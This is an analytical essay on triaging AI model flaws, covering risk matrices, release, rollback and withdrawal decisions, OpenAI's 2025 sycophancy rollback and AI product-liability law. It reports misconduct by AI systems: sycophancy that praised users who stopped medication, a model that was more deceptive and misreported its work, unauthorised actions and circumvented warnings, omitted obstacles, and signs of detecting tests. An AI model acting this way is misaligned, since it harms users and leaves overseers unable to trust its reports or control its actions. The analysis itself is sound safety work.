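The tic ranks first by number of cases, and the medical advice ranks last. To rank them by risk, the company also has to judge how bad each case is. There are 25 times as many emails as pieces of bad medical advice (5,000 ÷ 200), so the advice outranks the emails only if the average piece of bad advice is more than 25 times as bad as the average email.

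Reviewers can't record that judgement in many scoring systems. With Rabanser and colleagues' weights, the advice could count at most four times as much as the email, and on a severity scale from 1 to 5, at most five times as much. The designers set these limits in advance, so the email would come first whatever the reviewers believed about the medicine.

Reviewers may find it easier to compare effects on people than scores. Suppose one in ten users who get the advice stop their medicine, and one in ten of those end up in hospital. That makes two hospital admissions a week, some of which could end in death. Suppose also that one unapproved email in 100 does real damage, for instance by revealing a medical condition to an employer. That makes 50 damaging emails a week, along with 4,950 that are merely awkward. Many people would say the two admissions are worse than all those emails, but the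 answer depends on the emails and the medicines. Reviewers can discuss that comparison more usefully than whether "severe" should count as a 4 or a 5.

The reviewer uses the average harm here because it will be multiplied by the number of cases. The severity rating described earlier uses the worst credible outcome, which is right for deciding whether a behaviour is dangerous at all. Multiplying that outcome by all 200 cases would overstate the total harm by counting every piece of bad advice as a death.

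A behaviour with no credible path to harm, such as the tic, should have a severity of zero, so its total stays at zero however often it occurs. If reviewers gave the tic even a thousandth of the severity of an email, its million cases would count as much as 1,000 emails, and the company might fix it before a flaw that puts people in hospital. NHTSA similarly removes complaints about matters like the quality of seat upholstery before it assesses any risk.

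### Adding user control

So far the calculation assumes that users prevent none of the harm. To include user control, the reviewer can estimate what share of cases people catch in time and count only the rest.

If the company changes the email software to hold every message from the agent for ten minutes and alert the user, and 80% of users cancel the messages they didn't want, 1,000 unapproved emails a week still go out. Wrong medical advice is harder to catch because users can read it but can't tell that it's wrong. If 10% of them ask a doctor or pharmacist before acting on it, 180 cases remain. The advice now outranks the email problem if each case is more than about 5.6 times as bad as an unapproved email (1,000 ÷ 180), down from 25 times.

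A reviewer should not make the same adjustment twice. For example, the estimate that one in ten users stop their medicine may already exclude those who checked with a pharmacist first. If so, the reviewer should not subtract them again.

NHTSA's matrix gives a rougher answer. To use it, the company has to extend "injury" to other kinds of harm and put numbers on the frequency levels. In this example, level 1 is rarer than one in a million uses, each later level is ten times as common, and level 5 is anything more common than one in 1,000:

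| Behaviour | Severity level | Frequency level | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal tic | None | 5 | Not in the matrix |
| Email sent at once | 4 (moderate, hidden) | 3 | Red |
| Email held for ten minutes with an alert | 2 (moderate, noticeable) | 3 | Green |
| Advice to stop a medicine | 5 (severe, hidden) | 2 | Red |

The matrix gives the medical advice and the original email the same colour, so a reviewer can't tell from the colours which to fix first. It also rates the delayed email too leniently, because it scores a noticeable fault as though nearly everyone would notice it. Green suggests a low priority, but 1,000 people a week would still have the agent send something they didn't want, which a reviewer couldn't see from the colour alone.

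Under ISO 26262, the medical advice would get an S3 for severity and a C3 for controllability. If the company rated the frequency of questions about stopping a medicine as E2, the total would be 8, a grade B. A warning to ask a pharmacist first would bring the total down to 6 and the grade to QM if it made the harm simple enough to control to earn a C1. C1 means that at least 99% of people can usually avoid the harm, and the company would need to test that with real users.

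An agent's independence also matters. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more an agent does by itself, the more reliable it should have to be. In their view, an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but is not acceptable running alone.

### When to override the result

Neither a matrix nor a formula should have the final word on the worst harms. A company can write a few overrides in advance:

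1. A behaviour with no credible path to harm is a quirk, however common it is.
2. A behaviour that could credibly kill or seriously injure someone, or do other grave damage that nobody can undo, is a safety matter, however rare it is.
3. A behaviour covered by rule 2 is also launch-blocking if users can't reliably prevent the harm, unless the company has shown that it occurs less often than a limit it set beforehand.
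4. If a number is missing, the reviewer uses the worst value that the evidence allows.
5. Reports with the same cause and the same kind of harm count as one behaviour.

Under the first rule, the company can still fix the tic, but it doesn't rank the tic against the medicine and email problems. The second rule has precedents in car safety. A hidden, potentially fatal fault is never green in NHTSA's matrix, and the agency can shorten its usual process when a risk is severe.

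Without its limit, the third rule would block every release, because any assistant that discusses medicines will sometimes give dangerous advice. It is hard to say how low the limit should be. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. At one case per billion uses, the invented assistant would give dangerous advice once every ten weeks instead of 200 times a week. But a use of a chatbot isn't much like an hour of flight, and the company would need about three billion tests without a failure to show that it had met the target.

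A company could instead start from the harm it is willing to accept. If it decided on no more than one hospital admission a month, it would have to cut the current two a week by a factor of nearly nine, to about one piece of bad advice in 4.3 million uses. It could test this using only questions about prescribed medicines. If one use in 500 is such a question, the limit is about one failure in 8,700 of them, and some 26,000 realistic test questions without a failure would be good evidence that the assistant had met it. A company that releases the assistant without setting a limit still accepts some unknown number of admissions, though some people will find it distasteful to name an acceptable one.

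Reviewers should be cautious with missing data because it is easy to mistake for evidence of no risk. If a dangerous behaviour never appeared in testing, they should use the upper bound on its frequency that the tests allow. They should also assume a control rating of C3 until a test shows that users can prevent the harm.

If reviewers assumed the worst about every unknown, most reports would be rated red, and the colours would no longer separate serious flaws from minor ones. The company can avoid this by applying the fourth rule only when the possible harm is serious, and by giving a named person a deadline to find the missing number. Reviewers can then lower the rating if the evidence supports it.

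The fifth rule prevents a company from making a fault look small by splitting it across many reports. If staff file the medical advice under 20 different medicines, with the cases spread evenly, each report describes something that happens once in 10 million uses. That is frequency level 1, so all 20 reports are yellow instead of red. Vatanpour and colleagues quote a related warning from an international risk assessment standard that risks in a matrix can't be added together, so no number of low risks makes a medium one. NHTSA groups incidents that seem to share a fault and a consequence, and an AI company can do the same once it has traced the cause.

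A rating also needs review whenever the product changes. Jama Software lists doing the hazard assessment only once as a common mistake in car projects, because new hazards turn up during testing and trials. The delayed email is rated green only because users see the alert and have ten minutes to act on it. If the company later lets the agent work overnight, most users will be asleep when the alert arrives, and the fault will be red again.

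## Deciding whether to hold a release, patch it, roll it back or leave it alone

Once reviewers have rated a behaviour, the company has to choose a response based mainly on that rating, but also on how quickly each option would take effect and what else it might break. Retraining a model over several months is a reasonable way to get rid of a verbal tic, but it is too slow if the assistant is telling people to stop taking their medicine.

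### Six responses, from weakest to strongest

The times in this table are rough, and they assume that the company already knows what caused the behaviour.

| Response | Time to take effect | Cost and side effects | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document it | Hours | Very cheap, but helps only people who read the notes | The behaviour is a quirk, or users can easily avoid it |
| Change the system prompt | Hours | Cheap, but the model may ignore the instruction or get worse at something else | The possible harm is mild, or the company needs a stopgap |
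| Offer a setting | Days to weeks | Most people keep the default | Users differ in taste and can tell what they are choosing |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Expensive, and may introduce new faults | The model has learned the behaviour, and a stopgap is limiting the harm |
| Roll back to the previous version | About a day | Users lose the update's improvements | An update caused serious harm, and the older version is safer |
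| Withdraw the model or feature | Hours to days | Users lose something they may rely on | No available version is safe enough |

A company that finds the problem before release can also hold the model back or release it with limits. Holding it back is less disruptive than a withdrawal because nobody relies on the model yet. Before launching GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI said only a group of testers would at first be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

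Changing the system prompt is quick, but the side effects can be hard to predict. The line that Anthropic added to make Claude less wordy also made it worse at programming. An instruction can also remain after the problem it addressed is gone. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI advises developers who switch to that model to reconsider instructions like "be concise", because the model is already briefer than its predecessors. A company should therefore record why it added each line, and test whether the line is still necessary with the next model.

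A setting works well for differences in taste, such as whether an assistant is chatty or terse, because users can tell which they've got. But it does little about harm that users don't notice, such as a bad decision encouraged by flattery. Settings can also cause problems, as OpenAI's Nerdy personality did with the goblins.

Companies can combine these responses. Suppose a flaw harms 100 people a day and retraining takes six weeks. If the company does nothing else, the flaw harms 4,200 people before the new model is ready. A change to the system prompt that prevents 60% of the harm would reduce the total to 1,680. A rollback that takes one day would limit the total to 100, or to 40 if the company changed the prompt first. OpenAI changed the prompt and then rolled back the model in April 2025.

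### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to flatter users or agree with them whether or not they are right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made this tendency much worse.

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to a model's training separately and then combines them into one update. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This kind of signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable reply. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

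Some invented numbers show how this can happen. A user announces a plan to quit a steady job and put their savings into a weak business idea. The model produces a frank reply and a flattering one, and two signals score each of them from 0 to 1:

| Reply | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total if the primary signal counts for 90% | Total if each counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
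| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Training makes frank replies more likely under the first weighting and flattering ones more likely under the second, even though each signal's scores for the two replies stay the same. Flattering replies score higher overall once the thumbs signal counts for more than 37.5% of the total.

The update did well in most of its tests. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts without real users, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other people's. The users who got the new model seemed to like it.

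OpenAI's expert testers spend a lot of time talking to each new model before launch, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few experts had vague misgivings. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered trusting the metrics over the testers the biggest mistake.

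The rest happened within about a week:

- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished the next day.
- **Sunday, April 27:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- **Monday, April 28:** It began returning everyone to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.
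- **Friday, May 2:** It published its detailed account of what had gone wrong.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects flattering replies that users reported. Some were merely silly, such as praise for a business selling excrement on a stick. Others were alarming. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another user said that after an hour's conversation, ChatGPT insisted they were a messenger from God. These are users' accounts, but OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

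A reviewer who rated this behaviour by severity, frequency and user control would have called it a safety matter. A person who stops taking medication for psychosis can come to serious harm. The default model behaved this way in a product with 500 million weekly users, and users often don't notice flattery. The testers who worried about tone had noticed a symptom of a serious flaw, but OpenAI had no procedure for tracing the symptom to its cause.

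### Why the safety checks missed it

OpenAI had safety evaluations that could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone asking for help with a weapon. In the April update, the users meant no harm, and the model endangered them by agreeing with them.

OpenAI also tested replies to high-stakes questions about health and suicide. It doesn't explain why these tests didn't reveal the problem, but a model can give sound answers to direct medical questions and still applaud someone who mentions in passing that they've thrown away their pills. The company was also developing tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots and how models mirror their users, but the company hadn't yet made that work part of the release process. OpenAI had no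 release test for sycophancy, even though it had written in its Model Spec that models should avoid it.

The A/B test was unlikely to fill the gap. If one ChatGPT user in 100,000 is thinking about stopping a medicine they need, that makes 5,000 people among 500 million users. An A/B test with 100,000 users would include about one of them, and that person might well give the flattering reply a thumbs-up. The more serious problem was that the test and the new reward signal both relied partly on what users liked, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in the test.

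Testing each change separately didn't help either, because each had looked beneficial by itself and OpenAI thinks the combination may have caused the trouble. The company also evaluated the combined model, but without a test for sycophancy it had no good way to see the combination's effect.

### What OpenAI made launch-blocking

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good.

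OpenAI also promised other changes, including tests for sycophancy, an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback, and release notes that list known limitations even for small updates. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Willison welcomed the promise of better notes and compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a server outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality.

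The new rule would have given the testers' doubts more weight in April, but it's hard to apply because OpenAI didn't say how strong doubts have to be to stop a launch. Experienced testers probably feel that something is slightly off about many updates, and a company that blocked all those updates would struggle to release anything.

When testers have only an impression that something is wrong, a sensible middle course is to delay the launch briefly and run a specific test. The testers could write prompts in which users propose something unwise, give them to the old and new models, and count how often each model endorses the plan. If the old model did so 5% of the time and the new one 15%, about 140 prompts for each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A team could do that in a day or two. Detecting a smaller difference would take more prompts, but still far less work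 than rolling back a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

### Whether practice changed

OpenAI now publishes more about behaviour. Its GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, included results for sycophancy. On a test where lower scores are better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These are large improvements, though OpenAI designed the test and graded the results.

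Updates to existing models get more scrutiny too. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT in August 2026, it published safety results for that update, covering mental health and, for the first time, standards for users under 18. It ran the safety tests at the model's lowest reasoning settings because most people use the model that way. In September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra and similar models now had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as people intend, before its own staff could use them.

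The clearest sign of change came later that month, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had or hadn't done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

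The fault came partly from an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a task. An agent needs some persistence to be useful, but one that never gives up may go around an obstacle that someone put there on purpose. Jain said that finding the right balance remains difficult.

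One day later, OpenAI released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol. It still tried to get around warnings 23.5% of the time in one test, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, but GPT-6 Sol, the model it replaced, had done so 64.4% of the time. On a separate stress test of safety when using a computer, the failure rate fell from 17.4% to 4.3%. Holding back GPT-6.1 Sol would have left people using a model that behaved worse.

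These two decisions suggest that OpenAI gives a lot of weight to whether a model is better or worse than the one before it. That makes sense for an upgrade, because users will have one model or the other. But a new kind of product has no predecessor to compare it with, and even for upgrades, the comparison could allow a serious flaw to persist for years as long as each model was slightly better than the last. So a company also needs a fixed limit for the worst harms.

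OpenAI made a different decision in November about GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI released them anyway and added instructions in Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. It was still investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

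An omission like this can matter even when it looks trivial. Suppose someone asks an agent to add up a year's expenses and the file for March is missing. The user can find the file in a minute if the agent mentions the gap, but may otherwise submit accounts that are wrong by thousands of dollars. The severity varies with the task, but the user loses control whatever the task, because most people rely on the agent's report to find out whether anything went wrong.

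GPT-6.1 Astra had a similar weakness in reporting its work, and OpenAI held it back. Treating the GPT-6.2 models differently is defensible because GPT-6.1 Astra also went beyond its permissions, whereas the GPT-6.2 models took fewer improper actions and OpenAI had instructions that partly remedied the omissions. But the models may not always follow these instructions, and products that other developers build on the models won't include them unless those developers write something similar. Since the cause was still unknown at launch, the instructions are best seen as a stopgap until OpenAI can retrain the models.

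The test results may also be too favourable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores for the two models as a sign that safety is slipping. The results can't establish that, but a company that relies on tests to approve a launch should check the same behaviours in real use soon afterwards.

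Behaviour can now stop a launch at OpenAI, which is a change from April 2025. But GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled for deception and unauthorised action, which are easier to recognise as dangerous than excessive warmth. We can't infer from its cancellation whether OpenAI would hold back a popular model because a few testers found it too agreeable.

### Should personality count as a safety matter?

One argument against requiring formal approval of every model's personality is that OpenAI fixed the GPT-4o update quickly. It recognised the problem two days after the release was complete and removed the update within another two. Formal approval also takes time and delays improvements that might help people, including safety improvements. Judgements about personality are partly a matter of taste, too. If a company can block a launch because a model seems too cheerful, people with strong views about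 style could cite safety to win arguments that have nothing to do with harm.

Acting quickly once a flaw is noticed gives only limited protection. OpenAI could act within days because the flattery was so blatant that users immediately made fun of it. A model that was only slightly too agreeable might have gone unnoticed for months, as the increase in goblins nearly did, and Georgetown Law reports that AI experts have warned about subtler sycophancy that is harder to detect. Even in a few days, a flaw in such a widely used product can affect many people. OpenAI said it had come to recognise how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier.

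Many users liked GPT-4o's warmth and objected when OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT's menu at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Some said they had lost something like a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when families were already suing the company over the model's effects.

These users had a point. Warmth isn't a design flaw in itself, and a kind reply may help someone who is lonely or ill. Removing a model can also hurt people who have become attached to it, so a company should give them notice and, if possible, a replacement with a similar manner. But users' liking for a model is poor evidence that it's safe, since the users in the A/B test liked the April update too.

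OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted by Georgetown Law, says that the facts in a reply shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. A tester can separate warmth from agreement by asking the same question three times, once neutrally, once as someone who hopes the answer is yes and once as someone who hopes it is no. If the assistant is gentler with the hopeful user but gives the same verdict, only its manner has changed, and the company can safely offer a setting for that. If the verdict changes, the assistant is sycophantic, and a setting isn't enough. Emotional reliance needs its own test, because an assistant could give consistent, accurate answers and still encourage someone to depend on it instead of on other people.

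A third group thinks that companies still act too late. A Georgetown Law brief notes that OpenAI launched the April update despite its testers' doubts, after a year in which it had lost many of its safety researchers. The brief also cites a Financial Times report from two weeks before the update that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. As of July 2025, OpenAI had described its fixes only in general terms, and nobody outside the company could verify them. The brief quotes Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo, who said that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how developers build and train models. On this view, the rollback removed the worst of the problem but left people with an older model that was still too agreeable.

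OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra partly answers this criticism, because the company acted before any customer had the model. But The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Outsiders also can't easily judge whether the release standard is strict enough, because the report doesn't name the two safety evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor.

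Georgetown Law also asks whether OpenAI notified the people who had received the flattering replies, a question none of the six responses addresses. A rollback changes later replies but doesn't help someone who has already stopped taking their medication after ChatGPT encouraged them to. The company could have added a notice to conversations held while the update was live, explaining that the model had been too quick to agree and that users should reconsider any important decisions made with its help.

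## When the law treats a behaviour as a defect or a reportable incident

A company can lose a lawsuit over a behaviour it rated as minor, and it may have no legal duty to tell anyone about one it rated as a safety matter. Legal thresholds differ widely. Product liability law decides who pays after a product has hurt somebody. Vehicle recall law lets a regulator act before anyone gets hurt, and incident-reporting laws require companies to tell the authorities about certain events.

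### The two American tests

In a strict liability case, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. US courts have two main tests for a defective design, and states differ in which they use.

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The appointment assistant's premature "Booked!" fails this test because a dialysis patient who reads it expects the clinic to have accepted the booking, and jurors can understand that without expert testimony. The test is harder to apply when people have no settled expectations. Few could say, for example, how a chatbot should handle the third month of a conversation with somebody who is losing touch with reality. In *Soule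 v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases where jurors can judge from everyday experience how safely the product should have performed.

Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm. Courts weigh the severity and likelihood of the danger against the cost and drawbacks of the safer design. For example, the appointment assistant could wait for the clinic's answer before confirming. If that added two seconds to each of a million weekly bookings, users would spend about 29,000 extra hours a year waiting, worth roughly $580,000 at $20 an hour. The existing design endangers two patients a week, or 104 a year. If one in 100 of them dies, that is about one death a year, and US agencies value preventing a death at more than $10 million. The company could also show "Request sent" immediately and "Booked"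 later, at almost no cost, so the current design fails this test too.

California lets plaintiffs use either test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states expect the plaintiff to identify a better design, which is difficult for somebody who can't see how a model was trained.

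### The EU's new test

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes software a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. According to a summary by the European Parliament, it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. What a person is entitled to expect depends on what the public at large may expect, not on what the particular victim believed.

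Courts must consider all the circumstances, including nine listed factors. Here is how they might apply to the false "Booked!":

| Factor | The appointment assistant |
|---|---|
| Presentation, design, features and instructions | The word "Booked!" tells the patient that there is no need to check |
| Reasonably foreseeable use | Some people will book medical treatment |
| Any ability to keep learning or gain features after release | Further training could make early confirmations more common |
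| Foreseeable effects of other products used with it | The clinic's system sometimes rejects requests |
| When it went on the market or left the manufacturer's control | The company can still update it, so it remains under the company's control |
| Product safety requirements, including cybersecurity | Relevant if any apply to booking software |
| Recalls and other safety interventions | Withdrawing the feature would be relevant, but wouldn't prove a defect |
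| Specific needs of the intended users | Expectations are higher if the company markets it to dialysis patients |
| Failure of a product meant to prevent damage | Doesn't apply |

A court would very probably find the assistant defective. A disclaimer such as "Bookings may be inaccurate" wouldn't change that, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as lapses of concentration and the predictable behaviour of children.

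According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. But the preamble also says that information, such as the content of e-books, isn't a product. A company could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer about medicine is information too, and courts will have to settle that. The argument is weaker for "Booked!", where the software misreported the result of its own action.

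The directive covers fewer kinds of harm than a company's own severity scale should. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A student whose agent destroyed the only copy of a thesis could have a claim, but Lemkin's deleted business database wouldn't qualify. The directive also excludes purely economic losses, such as the $400 ticket to Lisbon, and privacy breaches that cause no other damage, such as the disclosure of a seller's address. Other laws may cover these losses.

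Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court will presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can contest any of these presumptions.

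A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect from the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. That would be hard to argue about flattery, which researchers had studied for years before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Releasing a fix doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so the directive gives companies little reason to delay one. Companies can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

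An assistant already on the market initially stays under the old rules. However, the directive treats a substantially modified product as new, even if the modification is a software update. If an update lets an existing chatbot spend money, and this creates a hazard that the original risk assessment didn't foresee, a claimant could argue that the new rules apply from the date of the update.

### Which countries have adopted it

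EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will probably be late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published on November 3, counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. That count leaves out Germany's law, published on October 27. Ireland had not published a draft by December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline. A directive generally can't create obligations between private parties until national law adopts it, so someone injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older rules.

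The national versions also differ slightly. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for easing the burden of proof, which helps claimants. German courts will be able to order suppliers and other third parties, as well as the defendant, to disclose evidence (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). If a travel company's AI agent runs on another company's model, the model's developer might have to produce its records.

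The directive doesn't bind the UK, apart from special arrangements for Northern Ireland. In October 2026 the UK's Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products too, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The consultation runs until January 14, 2027, and any change in the law is probably years away.

### The Garcia ruling

The best-known American ruling on chatbots concerns Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its developer, Character Technologies, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleges that he had become addicted to the app and was messaging one of its characters moments before his death. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to accept her allegations as true because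 it was deciding only whether the case could go ahead.

The company argued that its app was a service, so product liability didn't apply. US courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. One court had rejected a claim that a video game's content inspired a stabbing and made the game a defective product. But a Florida court had treated the taxi company Lyft's app as a product when a plaintiff claimed that the app's design distracted a driver, who then hit the plaintiff.

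Garcia's complaint covered both the app's content and its design. She objected to sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also objected that the app didn't confirm users' ages, lacked ways to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and didn't let users exclude indecent material. The court let the product claims proceed so far as they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

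This distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to flattery, which reaches the user only as words but can result from a reward signal that a company chose. The court counted human mannerisms among the design choices even though they also appear in the text of replies, so one could reasonably argue that a trained tendency to agree is a design choice too. A company would answer that this punishes it for the content of its model's replies. Evidence that a reward signal produced the flattery would support calling it a design defect, so the cause of a behaviour may matter in court as well as to the engineers who have to fix it.

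The court also allowed most of Garcia's other claims to proceed, including negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices, but dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Character Technologies and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

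In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that GPT-4o encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI designed it to foster dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting round ChatGPT's safeguards.

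Many similar suits followed. The San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) is an order on a petition to coordinate actions from several California counties, including *Shamblin*, *Lacey* and *Brooks*. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports twelve coordinated cases as of February. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the court found common questions of law and fact. Common questions make the cases more efficient to handle together, but the finding doesn't mean the court thinks the allegations are true.

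The litigation was still growing in late 2026:

- On October 14, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, report. They allege that the company's marketing presented ChatGPT as safe, although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger.
- On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two over alleged psychosis. It expected them to join the coordinated cases.
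- On October 27, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued over her death. They allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication.
- On November 25, OpenAI was still asking a Florida federal court to dismiss suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

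A separate federal lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated a man's belief that his mother was spying on him. The man, Soelberg, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the federal case can continue alongside a California state court suit over the same deaths.

None of these developments establishes that ChatGPT is defective. Even the basic question from *Garcia*, whether a chatbot is a product, is unsettled, because one federal trial judge's ruling doesn't bind another. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argues in the Florida shooting cases that ChatGPT isn't a product. The attorneys general may be able to avoid the question, because consumer protection law can penalise misleading marketing whether or not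 the thing marketed is a product.

### What companies say in their defence

The broadest defence is that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies as speech. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, relies on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. In that case, two people followed a mushroom guide, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because the threat of lawsuits might stop authors writing about anything risky. FIRE warns that broad liability would push AI companies to block practical answers about health, repairs and chemicals, which are among the most useful.

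That is a serious drawback, and the risk-utility test should count it. But *Winter* helps AI companies less than it first appears to. The court distinguished books from technical tools such as aeronautical charts, and suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product. FIRE itself accepts that an agent taking action in the world may not raise the same issue as a wrong answer about a mushroom, and an agent that buys an unwanted ticket is taking an action rather than sharing an idea.

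In *Garcia*, the court let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech, but it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech, because the company had compared its app to video games and social media without explaining what they had in common. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls this analysis cursory and describes the group's brief supporting an immediate appeal. The ruling left open whether chatbot output is speech, so it isn't authority for saying that such output has no protection.

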